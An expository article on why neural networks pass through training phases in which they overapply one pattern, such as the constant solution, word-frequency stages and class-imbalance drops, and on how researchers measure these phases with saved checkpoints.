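# Why models in training temporarily overapply one learned pattern to every input

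## What overapplying a pattern looks like and how it is measured

Early in training, a language model often gives the same answer to many different questions. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) gave 100 grade-school science questions to early training versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. For many of the questions, the output was only repeated newline characters. Versions from later in training write ordinary text.

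Overapplication is the use of one learned output, rule or strategy on inputs that call for different ones. It is sometimes a lasting defect, but much of it is a transient phase, a stretch of training with a distinctive behavior that is absent before and after. Such phases occur in image classifiers and generators, language models, and agents that learn from reward. A developer who looks only at the finished model will usually see no sign of them.

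### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It uses the gradient to change each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each model in *Pythia* for 143,000 steps, using batches of about 2.1 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

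A language model's task is to predict the next token. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that was the second candidate, the loss is about 1.4. The formula does not require the logits to depend on the prompt. A model whose logits are the same for every prompt still produces valid probabilities, and if these match how common each token is, its loss will be well below that of uniform guessing.

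The training loss is an average over many thousands of predictions. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, an essay on training dynamics, points out that this average combines things a model may learn at quite different times. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which a smooth average loss hid separate jumps in individual skills. The loss curve is therefore a poor way to detect overapplication. Researchers instead use checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. They can load a checkpoint and test it as if training had ended there.

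### Four kinds of overapplication

Cases differ mainly in how much of the input the output depends on.

At one extreme, the model produces the same output for every input. Examples include the newlines and a classifier that assigns every photograph to the same class.

A frequency-driven output also ignores the input, or nearly so, but it spreads probability over many options in proportion to how common they are in the training data. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) followed four language models and found that all of them passed through a stage in which their predictions approached raw word frequencies, before context began to count. Trott's illustration is that a model with no other knowledge of language does best by giving "the" a high probability and "zoologist" a low one. The same thing then happens with longer chunks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent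 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers more than 1,400 checkpoints and reports that models lean too heavily on the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer and longer sequences. (Once pairs are involved the model is using a little of the input, so this category has a blurry edge.)

A heuristic is a simple rule whose output depends on the input and is right for many inputs but wrong for the rest. For example, the sensible way to continue "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom handed the basket to" is with "Anna". A model that has learned little besides copying names it has already seen will favor "Tom", the name that appears twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that this copying makes released models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters do worse than guessing around training steps 1,000 to 2,000.

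The remaining kind is a dominant strategy or format, which governs how the model produces an answer. Given three worked arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, a model may simply write 4 for the next problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large models switching in and out of this sort of shortcut, a behavior it calls mode-hopping. Answering every request with a bulleted list would be another example. This kind differs from a heuristic in degree, and some cases could fit either category.

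Different kinds of overapplication produce different test scores. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. A model whose answers don't depend on the questions will score about 50%. A score far below 50% means that the model's answers do depend on the questions, but that it is applying a rule that tends to give the wrong answer. This only works if the test is balanced, which is why *Copying Before Suppression* balances both which name appears twice and which name comes first.

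### Overfitting, grokking and permanent collapse

Three other phenomena look similar from a distance.

An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, because it has in effect stored the answers. An overapplied pattern fails on the training examples too. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments with small models, every step drew a fresh batch of 256 examples, so training loss and test loss practically coincided and there was no fixed set to memorize. The models still went through a phase of repeating themselves. (Usage in the literature is loose. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* describes models as overfitting to token frequencies, but there the word only means relying on them too much.)

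Grokking is late generalization after memorization. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on those pairs quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the rest stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training set and then rose to nearly 100%. This late jump looks a lot like the end of an overapplication phase. But before the jump, the network had memorized thousands of separate correct answers and did not yet have a rule that worked on the other pairs, whereas a network that overapplies a pattern uses it on every input. Grokking also needs a fixed training set, as Gopalani and Hu stress, and in Nanda and colleagues' experiments it did not occur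 without regularization, a penalty that discourages large parameters.

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's output, as when an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture, and it can be permanent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests of a finished model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The experimenters asked it to draw answers from a stated distribution, for instance one option 30% of the time and another 70%. For every target distribution that called for any variety, the model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. When it answered real survey questions as an assigned persona, 57 of 100 persona-question combinations produced an identical response in all 50 calls.

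That result differs from a transient phase because training was already over. It also differs because all 50 calls put the same question to the model. A model could answer a given question the same way every time and still answer different questions differently, which would be a lack of variety but not overapplication. Studies that report "low diversity" do not always make clear which of the two they measured.

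One checkpoint cannot settle whether a collapse is temporary. That takes checkpoints from before and after it.

### How checkpoint studies work

Researchers usually study these phases with Pythia, a suite of 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained two models of each size, one on a large text collection and one on a version of it with near-duplicates removed, and kept the order of the data the same across sizes. They published 154 checkpoints per model: one from before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. BLOOM, another family of large language models in their comparison, offered eight. The doubling schedule at the start is especially useful here because many early phases begin and end within the first few thousand steps.

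A single run per model size can't show whether a phase comes from the training method or from the random seed, a number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore added nine runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, producing about 7,000 more checkpoints.

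Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models trained from different random seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, even though accuracy mostly rose over that period. Since the models agreed more when they were less accurate, they presumably shared something crude. Trott, discussing a similar pattern in another comparison of seeds, hypothesizes that the models share simple word statistics. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw a sudden, strong preference for "male" words on one bias test between steps 100 and 1,000, just as the models began to learn gender agreement, but they warn that such bias tests are not very reliable.

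The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are larger and more recent. Ai2 publishes OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The first stage of their training alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This makes OLMo better for studying phases that occur late in training.

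Whichever suite they use, researchers have to get answers out of models that may not be able to write a sentence. Forced choice is the common solution. The researcher disregards what the model would write and compares the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers. For a question $x$ with four options, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) defines the model's choice as

$$\hat{y} = \underset{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(c \mid x)$$

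that is, whichever letter has the highest probability. There is a cost to this. Suppose a checkpoint puts 90% of its probability on a newline, 0.2% on "A" and 0.1% on each of the other letters. Forced choice records the answer "A", and the newlines disappear from the results. The method is good for detecting a preference among listed answers and useless for detecting a fixed output that is not on the list.

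Chance-level accuracy is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model has learned nothing, that it has learned something it can't yet use, or that it gives the same answer to every input. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that an OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on 17 billion tokens named the right item out of four 24.9% of the time, about what guessing would give, even though its internal vectors already showed considerable task-related organization.

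Entropy separates out the last of these. It measures how spread out a set of outputs is. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to option $i$, then

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The Shannon entropy of the outputs is 0 when every output is the same and 1 bit when two options split evenly. Gopalani and Hu apply the same formula to the tokens inside a single output to measure how repetitive it is. In an invented example, a test has 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer to 50 of them is "yes".

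| Checkpoint | "Yes" outputs | "No" outputs | Accuracy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Step 100 | 90 | 10 | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| Step 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Step 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 1.00 bit |

At step 100 the outputs are still unrelated to the questions, so 45 of the 90 "yes" outputs and 5 of the 10 "no" outputs are correct, 50 in total. The entropy is $0.9\log_2(1/0.9) + 0.1\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 0.47 bits. Over the first three checkpoints the model goes from guessing to answering "yes" every time, but accuracy stays the same, so a plot of accuracy alone would show no change before step 1,000. Entropy alone is not enough either, because the guessing model and the competent one both have an entropy of 1 bit, as would a model with a misleading heuristic that got 90 of the questions wrong.

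### Where the measurements mislead

A phase that begins and ends between two checkpoints leaves no record, which has been an obstacle for research. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) set out to track how models acquire linguistic knowledge using a public suite, but for many tasks the earliest trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already had close to the final amount of that knowledge. The researchers had to train their own models and save 29 more checkpoints before that point. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) rejects the original OLMo models because their first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, and *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) rejects BLOOM for a similar reason. Ai2 has since tried to address this with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which provides checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, from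 a rerun that does not exactly match the original. But each step is about 2.1 million tokens, so the first checkpoint after initialization still comes at roughly 2.1 billion tokens, a span in which Pythia has ten checkpoints.

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss overapplication late in training. On the arithmetic test with answers running 1, 2, 3, Wen and colleagues measured the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 81% accuracy after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Without the middle checkpoint, the skill would have looked stable. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) uses 222 checkpoints per run, with gaps that widen steadily as training goes on. This spacing is probably sensible for studying early phases, but it leaves the widest gaps late in training, when these reversals occur.

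Relying on a single seed causes a different kind of error. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, and the curve of accuracy against model size looked smooth for some seeds and abrupt for others. A single-seed curve over training steps, rather than model size, could mislead in the same way. Averaging over seeds does not really solve the problem. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the mean of 50% describes none of them, and if each run dips at a slightly different step, the average shows a longer, shallower dip than any single run had.

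The early phases of training seem to vary little between random seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found largely consistent dynamics across seeds, and their accuracy check flagged only two outliers among 50 runs, both at the largest model size. But a single run is weak evidence about behaviors near the limit of what a model can learn.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, exaggerates small preferences. Suppose a checkpoint gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 on every question, a logit difference of 0.04. Greedy decoding produces 100 "yes" answers out of 100 and an output entropy of zero, as it would if the probability of "yes" were 0.99. Random sampling from the same probabilities would produce about 51 "yes" answers and 49 "no". Forced choice has the same problem because it also keeps only the most probable option. A frequency-driven model can therefore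 look like a fixed-output one, because the most common token is chosen every time. The Pythia newlines come from greedy decoding, so this exaggeration may partly explain them. It is unlikely to explain them fully, because Gopalani and Hu also found that the models' internal vectors had become nearly parallel, and that finding held under random sampling.

Pass/fail scores can make smooth change look sudden. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many abilities seemed to appear abruptly in larger models because of the metrics researchers chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if an underlying score $z$ rises gradually and the benchmark reports only whether $z > \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when $z$ crosses $\tau$. Tests that require a whole answer to be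 right have a similar effect. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.5, it gets the full answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 this rises to 11%, and at 0.95 to 60%.

This argument was useful, but it does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reexamines intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous metrics, including the probability of the correct answer, and still finds a tipping point. Zhao and colleagues' two clusters remained when they replaced accuracy with loss. Wen and colleagues' reversals also appear in the raw probabilities. Grokking is a mixed case because test accuracy jumps, but measures that Nanda and colleagues built from the network's internal algorithm improve continuously beforehand.

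The danger for measuring overapplication is greatest with forced choice between two answers, which is a pass/fail score with its threshold at a logit difference of zero. If the probability of "yes" drifts from 0.51 to 0.49 on every question, the recorded behavior flips from all "yes" to all "no", even though the logit difference changes by only 0.08.

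## Learning the average answer before using the input

The crudest pattern a network can overapply is a single answer for every input. The loss and the training labels determine which answer is best. Suppose a model must give the same output $c$ for all $N$ training examples, whose labels are $y_1, \dots, y_N$. With squared error, the average loss is

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - c)^2$$

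If a model gives the same answer $c$ for every input, the derivative of its mean squared error with respect to $c$ is $-\frac{2}{N}\sum_i (y_i - c)$, which is zero only when $c$ equals the mean label $\bar{y}$. With the labels 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best constant is 0.25, which gives an average loss of about 0.19. Always answering 0 is exactly right for three of the four examples but gives a higher average loss of 0.25.

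Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this best constant the optimal constant solution. In classification, each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class, so the mean label is the list of class frequencies. The logarithmic loss from the previous section, called cross-entropy, has its minimum at the same frequencies. (For a language model, they are the frequencies of the tokens in its training text.)

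In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple type of network first learns the constant solution, which gives the average answer for every input, even though a network could in principle use the input from the first step. They then looked for the same phase in image classifiers and in people.

### A network simple enough to solve

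The simple type is a two-layer linear network. It multiplies the input $x$ by one matrix of weights and the result by another, so its output is $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. Exact equations can still describe the whole course of training if the weights start small and the steps are tiny.

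These equations need two summaries of the training data. One is the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$, the average over all examples of each label entry times each input feature. The other, $\Sigma^{x}$, does the same for pairs of input features. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the first matrix into modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$$

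Each mode $\alpha$ pairs an input pattern $v_\alpha$ with an output pattern $u_\alpha$ and has strength $s_\alpha$ in the data. In a set of animal photographs, one mode might link furry textures to the labels for mammals. The constant mode links the average input to the average label, and the other modes describe how the examples differ.

During training the network acquires the same modes, each with its own strength $a_\alpha(t)$ at time $t$:

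$$a_\alpha(t) = \frac{a_0\, s_\alpha}{a_0\, d_\alpha + (s_\alpha - a_0\, d_\alpha)\, e^{-2 s_\alpha t/\tau}}$$

Here $d_\alpha$ is the eigenvalue of $\Sigma^x$ for that input pattern, which measures how strongly the pattern is present in the inputs. The starting strength is $a_0$, and $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The curve is S-shaped and satisfies $\tau\, da/dt = 2a(s - d\,a)$. The factor $a$ on the right explains the slow start. A mode's strength is a product of weights from the two layers, so while both are near zero, each gets almost no gradient. Growth stops when $a$ reaches $s/d$.

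The data strength $s$ is also in the exponent, so stronger modes grow faster. Suppose the input eigenvalue is 1, the initial strength is 0.01 and the time constant is 1, with $s = 2$ for the constant mode and $s = 1$ for a distinguishing mode. The two modes then grow as follows, as shares of their final values.

| Time | Constant mode | Distinguishing mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 2.7% |
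| 1 | 22% | 7% |
| 1.32 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 94% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 80% |

The distinguishing mode reaches half its final value only at about $t = 2.30$, when the constant mode is already at 98% of its own. After the constant mode has mostly grown and before the distinguishing mode has, the network outputs mostly the average answer, with a weak dependence on the input.

### Why the constant mode comes first

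Most networks have bias terms, adjustable numbers that a layer adds whatever the input is. A bias in the first layer is equivalent to a weight on an extra input feature that always equals 1. Since every example has this feature, it strengthens the constant mode without changing the others.

A small example shows the size of this effect. It has eight inputs, each with its own input unit, and a hierarchy of 14 labels: two that each apply to four inputs, four that each apply to two, and eight that each apply to one. Without a bias, the constant mode has a strength of $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33. The mode that separates the two groups of four has the same strength, so the network learns the broadest distinction as quickly as the average. With a bias, the strength of the constant mode triples to about 0.99.

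The bias has this effect even if it starts at zero, because training can change it. A bias in the output layer acts even faster. Under squared error, it changes at a rate proportional to the mean label minus the network's mean output, so it learns at full speed from the first step. A first-layer bias affects the output only through the second layer's weights, which start small.

Rubruck and colleagues' theorem covers a broader range of data. It uses two similarity matrices, one comparing every pair of training inputs and the other every pair of labels. The theorem assumes that all entries are positive and that the constant pattern, which weights every example equally, is an eigenvector of both matrices, with no other pattern sharing its eigenvalue. Under these assumptions, the constant pattern is the strongest mode of the input-output correlation. The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem,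 which states that a matrix of positive numbers has only one eigenvector with all-positive entries (up to scale), and that this eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. Since the constant pattern is all-positive, it has the largest eigenvalue in both matrices. Roughly, if every example resembles every other to some degree, what they share outweighs any single difference.

The constant pattern is an exact eigenvector only if every example has the same total similarity to the rest, and real photographs meet this condition only approximately at best. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. In the eight-input example, the label similarities have a tie, yet the constant mode is still dominant once there is a bias.

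More recent theory suggests that the order depends on the setup. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) studies networks whose layers add their results to a running total. In one setting, the network first learns the constant part of the target, while the higher powers are suppressed. In another, the target has no constant part, and the network learns the linear term first. So learning the constant first is probably a strong tendency of common architectures and datasets rather than a law of gradient descent.

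The learning dynamics also depend on depth. In a one-layer linear network, each mode learns at a speed that depends on $d$, not $s$, and grows fastest at the start instead of following an S-shaped curve. Rubruck and colleagues still saw the constant solution in one-layer networks with biases, but these networks moved past it more quickly than deeper ones.

### The phase in image classifiers

Practical networks are not linear, so the theory is only a guide to what to look for in them. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on eight classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They replaced the usual labels with a hierarchy in which some labels apply to several digits and others to one. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

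Early in training, the network's output for a broad label rose for all the digits at once, including those the label did not apply to. The average distance between the network's outputs and the constant solution fell close to zero, then grew again as the network learned to tell the digits apart. The same thing happened with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and with CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. CelebA's labels are naturally uneven, so the experimenters did not need to rearrange them.

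Convolutional networks went through this phase even without bias terms, which the argument about biases can't explain. Rubruck and colleagues attribute this to something like a constant feature in the images themselves. They found that a single, nearly constant eigenvector dominated the matrix of similarities between MNIST images. CIFAR-10 and CelebA gave similar results.

They tested this with a modified dataset that they call "orthogonal" MNIST. They copied each class of digit into its own region of a larger image, so that images of different classes had no overlap, and again trained networks without bias terms. These networks did not move toward the constant solution. The digits were the same as before, so this is good evidence that overlap between the classes had been driving the phase. It also means that the phase should be hard to avoid in ordinary image classification, where the inputs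 overlap and the networks usually have biases as well. (The theory predicts that adding biases back would restore the phase on the orthogonal images.)

### Do people do the same thing?

Rubruck and colleagues turned the hierarchical task into a game for people. On each trial, participants saw one of eight planets and had to pick the three plants that grew there. Some plants grew on more planets than others. Participants got full feedback after each choice and had to repeat any trial they got wrong until they got it right. Ten people trained for about an hour a day over three days.

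The test for the constant solution was the true-negative rate, which is the share of plants not belonging to a planet that the participant correctly left out. Random guessing gives the same rate at every level of the hierarchy. Early on, the participants' rate dropped for the most widely shared plants because they chose those plants for planets where they did not grow. A second group, 46 people recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks with biases and convolutional networks showed a similar drop. Linear networks without biases learned the task with no drop, so learning the task does not always produce one.

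There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison:

- It is qualitative. People and networks learn on such different timescales that Rubruck and colleagues did not try to match the curves. They also had to convert the networks' continuous outputs into three sampled choices.
- The main statistical test averages all the blocks in a day. It supports a difference between levels that changes over the three days, but it does not isolate the early drop.
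- The experiment can't identify the cause. People may have something like a bias term, or the planets may simply have looked alike.
- A participant who remembers only that certain plants are often right could choose them deliberately as the best available guess. The button presses would be the same, though the process would have little in common with gradient descent.

A follow-up, *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), looked at what comes after the constant stage. In the study, 87 people sorted cartoon bees into good and bad using three features. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but misclassified some of the bees. Both people and small neural networks learned the bees that fit the simple rules faster than the exceptions. The experimenters then hid one feature of each bee. Among 20 participants who had mastered a suitable version of the task, those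 who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied more on it when another feature was hidden. This is some evidence, from a small sample, that an early shortcut can persist after people stop relying on it alone.

Similarities between how people and networks learn have also appeared on other tasks. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and a set of transformers on a rule-learning task and found that both responded very similarly to changes in the variety of the examples. They did not test for the constant solution.

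### When one class outnumbers the rest

If two classes are equally common, the constant solution gives each a probability of 50%, so the network's output favors neither. With 60 examples of one class for each example of the other, it gives the larger class about 98%. A program that picks the most probable class will then assign every input to the larger class, and would do so even at a ratio of two to one.

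In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained a classifier at the 60-to-1 ratio and measured recall, the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly. Within the first pass through the data, recall rose to 100% for the majority class and fell to 0% for the minority class. They call this the minority initial drop.

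Their explanation looks at the gradient of each class separately. Let $g$ be the gradient of the minority's part of the loss, $C$ the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of $g$, and $\alpha$ the angle between the two gradients. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the minority's loss by about

$$-\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

The minority's loss falls only if the expression in parentheses is positive. When the two gradients are equally long, this is true for any angle between them below 180 degrees. At the start of training, $C$ is roughly proportional to the imbalance, and for $C = 60$ the angle must be below about 91 degrees, so almost any conflict between the classes raises the minority's loss. Some conflict is unavoidable because the two classes' gradients for the output biases point in exactly opposite directions.

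The phase ends when the network gets the majority examples right, which shrinks their gradient until it is comparable in size to the minority's. Francazi and colleagues therefore expect the phase's length to grow in proportion to the imbalance. They also point out that the cause is the difference in gradient size, not the class counts themselves. A class that is harder to learn could be affected in the same way.

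A model that has learned only the majority's patterns can still rely heavily on its input instead of giving a constant answer. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study a "stereotypical predictor", a model that has learned everything useful about the majority and nothing specific to the minority. They split the loss into a majority part and a minority part and prove that, when the minority part is small enough, each solution for the majority alone has a unique counterpart for the full data very close by. Training covers the remaining distance slowly because the gradients are tiny so close to a solution.

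In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues started a network at the stereotypical predictor for a two-class image dataset in which the minority made up about 3% of the examples, then trained it on all the data. The network took 469 passes on average to reach the nearby full solution, although its parameters changed by only about 0.6% of their overall size. Because the researchers chose this starting point deliberately, 469 passes is not the length of a naturally occurring phase. But typical training budgets are a few hundred passes, so a developer might well stop before the network has caught up. People would then use a model still in a phase that more training would, in theory, have ended.

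### Favoring a class before any training

A network may also give nearly every input the same answer before training begins. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, ran photographs of dogs and cats through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With one design, a network usually classified about half the images as dogs. With another, the share classified as dogs was most often close to 0% or 100%.

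The cause is the way random weights interact with the rest of the design. Each output unit has an average value over the whole dataset, and that average depends on the random weights. If the averages of two output units are far apart, and each unit varies little from one image to the next, then the same unit wins every time. Francazi and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of a unit's average across random initializations}}{\text{variance of its output across inputs}}$$

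When $\gamma$ is near zero, the guesses split evenly between classes, and when it is very large, every guess goes to one class. In the one-hidden-layer model, the bias appears exactly when the hidden units have nonzero averages over the data. They usually do with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, because its output is never negative. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of units, makes the imbalance worse, as do inputs that are not centered on zero. Extra layers amplify an existing imbalance but can't create one.

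Such a bias limits accuracy. If two classes are equally common and the network assigns 90% of the images to one class, it can classify at most 60% of them correctly. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it.

An untrained network's bias toward one class is not strictly overapplication of a learned pattern, because the network has not learned anything yet. At an early checkpoint, this initial bias is easy to confuse with the constant solution, where the network has learned to predict the majority class for every input. Comparing runs with different random seeds helps distinguish them, because the class favored by the initial bias changes with the seed, while the majority class stays the same. A checkpoint from before training also helps, because any bias in it cannot have been learned.

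In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Before training, the network gave one arbitrary class a probability close to 1 on average. During the first pass through the data, the average probability for each class moved to about 0.1, which is the average answer for ten equally common classes. Accuracy hardly changed over this period and rose only later, when the network began to use the images.

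Whether the network stopped favoring one class depended on the loss function. With cross-entropy, it corrected the imbalance quickly. Pellegrino and colleagues also tried a loss that ignores any example whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 or less, a rule meant to protect against mislabeled data. For examples from the other nine classes, this probability started far below the cutoff. Even after the average had risen to about 0.1 for these classes, almost all of the training signal still came from the favored class. The network went back to favoring that class, and accuracy on the other nine stayed poor through all 20 passes.

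### What shortens the phase

A developer can start the network at the constant solution so that training doesn't need any steps to find the average. With a softmax output, this means setting the bias for each class to the logarithm of that class's frequency and keeping the other output weights small. If one class is 60 times as common as the other, their biases would differ by about 4.1.

The evidence for this is thin. *Speeding-up One-vs-All Training for Extreme Classification via Smart Initialization* (2021) tests a related method on a dataset with about 13,000 possible labels, where nearly every label is absent from any given example. Starting each classifier with a bias toward "absent" greatly reduced the initial loss, but training made no substantial progress during the first iteration, and another starting point overtook it after some iterations. This fits the theory, since the bias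 saves the network from learning the average but doesn't help it learn how the inputs differ. The bias also doesn't get rid of the constant answer, because a network that starts at the class frequencies labels everything as the majority class from step zero.

For unbalanced classes, it works better to change how much each class influences each step. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* describes a version of gradient descent that scales each class's gradient to the same length. This removes the minority drop when every step uses the whole dataset. In the 60-to-1 experiment, the method needed about 200 passes to beat ordinary gradient descent's best performance in 3,500. With small batches, rescaling isn't enough, because a gradient computed from a handful of minority examples often points in the wrong direction. Francazi and colleagues found that putting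 equal numbers of each class in every batch consistently prevented the drop.

Another option, based on the growth equation, is to start with larger weights. If the initial strength in the worked example is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the constant mode reaches half its final value at $t = 0.74$ and the distinguishing mode at $t = 1.10$. The gap between them shrinks from 0.97 to 0.36. This calculation is only for the linear network, and large initial weights cause other problems in practice.

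Changes to the inputs and architecture can reduce the bias of untrained networks. *Initial Guessing Bias* recommends centering the inputs on zero and shifting the ReLU to bring its average output closer to zero. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, studied normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network. Normalizing after the ReLU consistently gave balanced initial guesses, while normalizing before it often left the network favoring one class. In a separate experiment on balanced data, a biased start in networks without normalization led to an accuracy gap between classes that lasted through early training. A developer who compares designs using short training runs could therefore pick one that does well on only some of the classes.

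### A fallback in finished networks

The constant solution can come back after training, when a network receives inputs unlike anything in its training data. Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks and transformers. As the inputs became less familiar, for example through added noise or rotation, the outputs moved toward the constant solution. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network.

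Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the network's internal signals. A trained network's weights respond mainly to patterns common in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant solution.

Whether this fallback is useful depends on the constant solution. In one test on CIFAR-10, a network predicted the reward for each possible action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the data, naming any given class earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained,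 because its constant solution is a list of class frequencies and abstaining is never the correct label.

Kang and colleagues tested only finished networks, so their experiments can't show whether the early phase survives in them, and part of their theory suggests that it doesn't. They show that in a simplified network with one output bias, the final bias depends on the training examples that the finished network classifies by the narrowest margin. The end of training therefore determines the fallback, at least in that network. The final bias approximates the constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

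## Image generators that fall back on a few memorized outputs

A network that has learned more than the average answer may still produce a familiar output when the input calls for a new one. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested them on small blue circles, a combination missing from the training images. Partway through training, the generators tended to draw a familiar kind instead, such as a small red circle. In some runs, they later drew small blue circles almost every time.

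These generators were diffusion models, in which the fallback is often temporary. In generative adversarial networks, an older design, a similar-looking fallback can last throughout training because it has a different cause.

### Combining concepts in a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, a developer takes an image, adds a random amount of noise and has the network predict the noise. The usual loss is squared error, so the best prediction is again an average, taken only over the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. To generate a picture, the developer starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. A text-conditioned model also receives a caption in numerical form, which narrows down the possible images. Experimenters often replace the caption with a short list of numbers, such as one number for size and three for color, so they don't mistake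 a language problem for an image problem.

No training set contains every combination of size, color and shape, so a useful generator has to combine concepts that never appeared together. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, counted how many concepts separate a new combination from the nearest one in training. Their models learned combinations one concept away before those two away. The ability to combine concepts seemed to appear suddenly, partly because their score multiplies the probabilities of getting each concept right, so it stays low until all of them are high.

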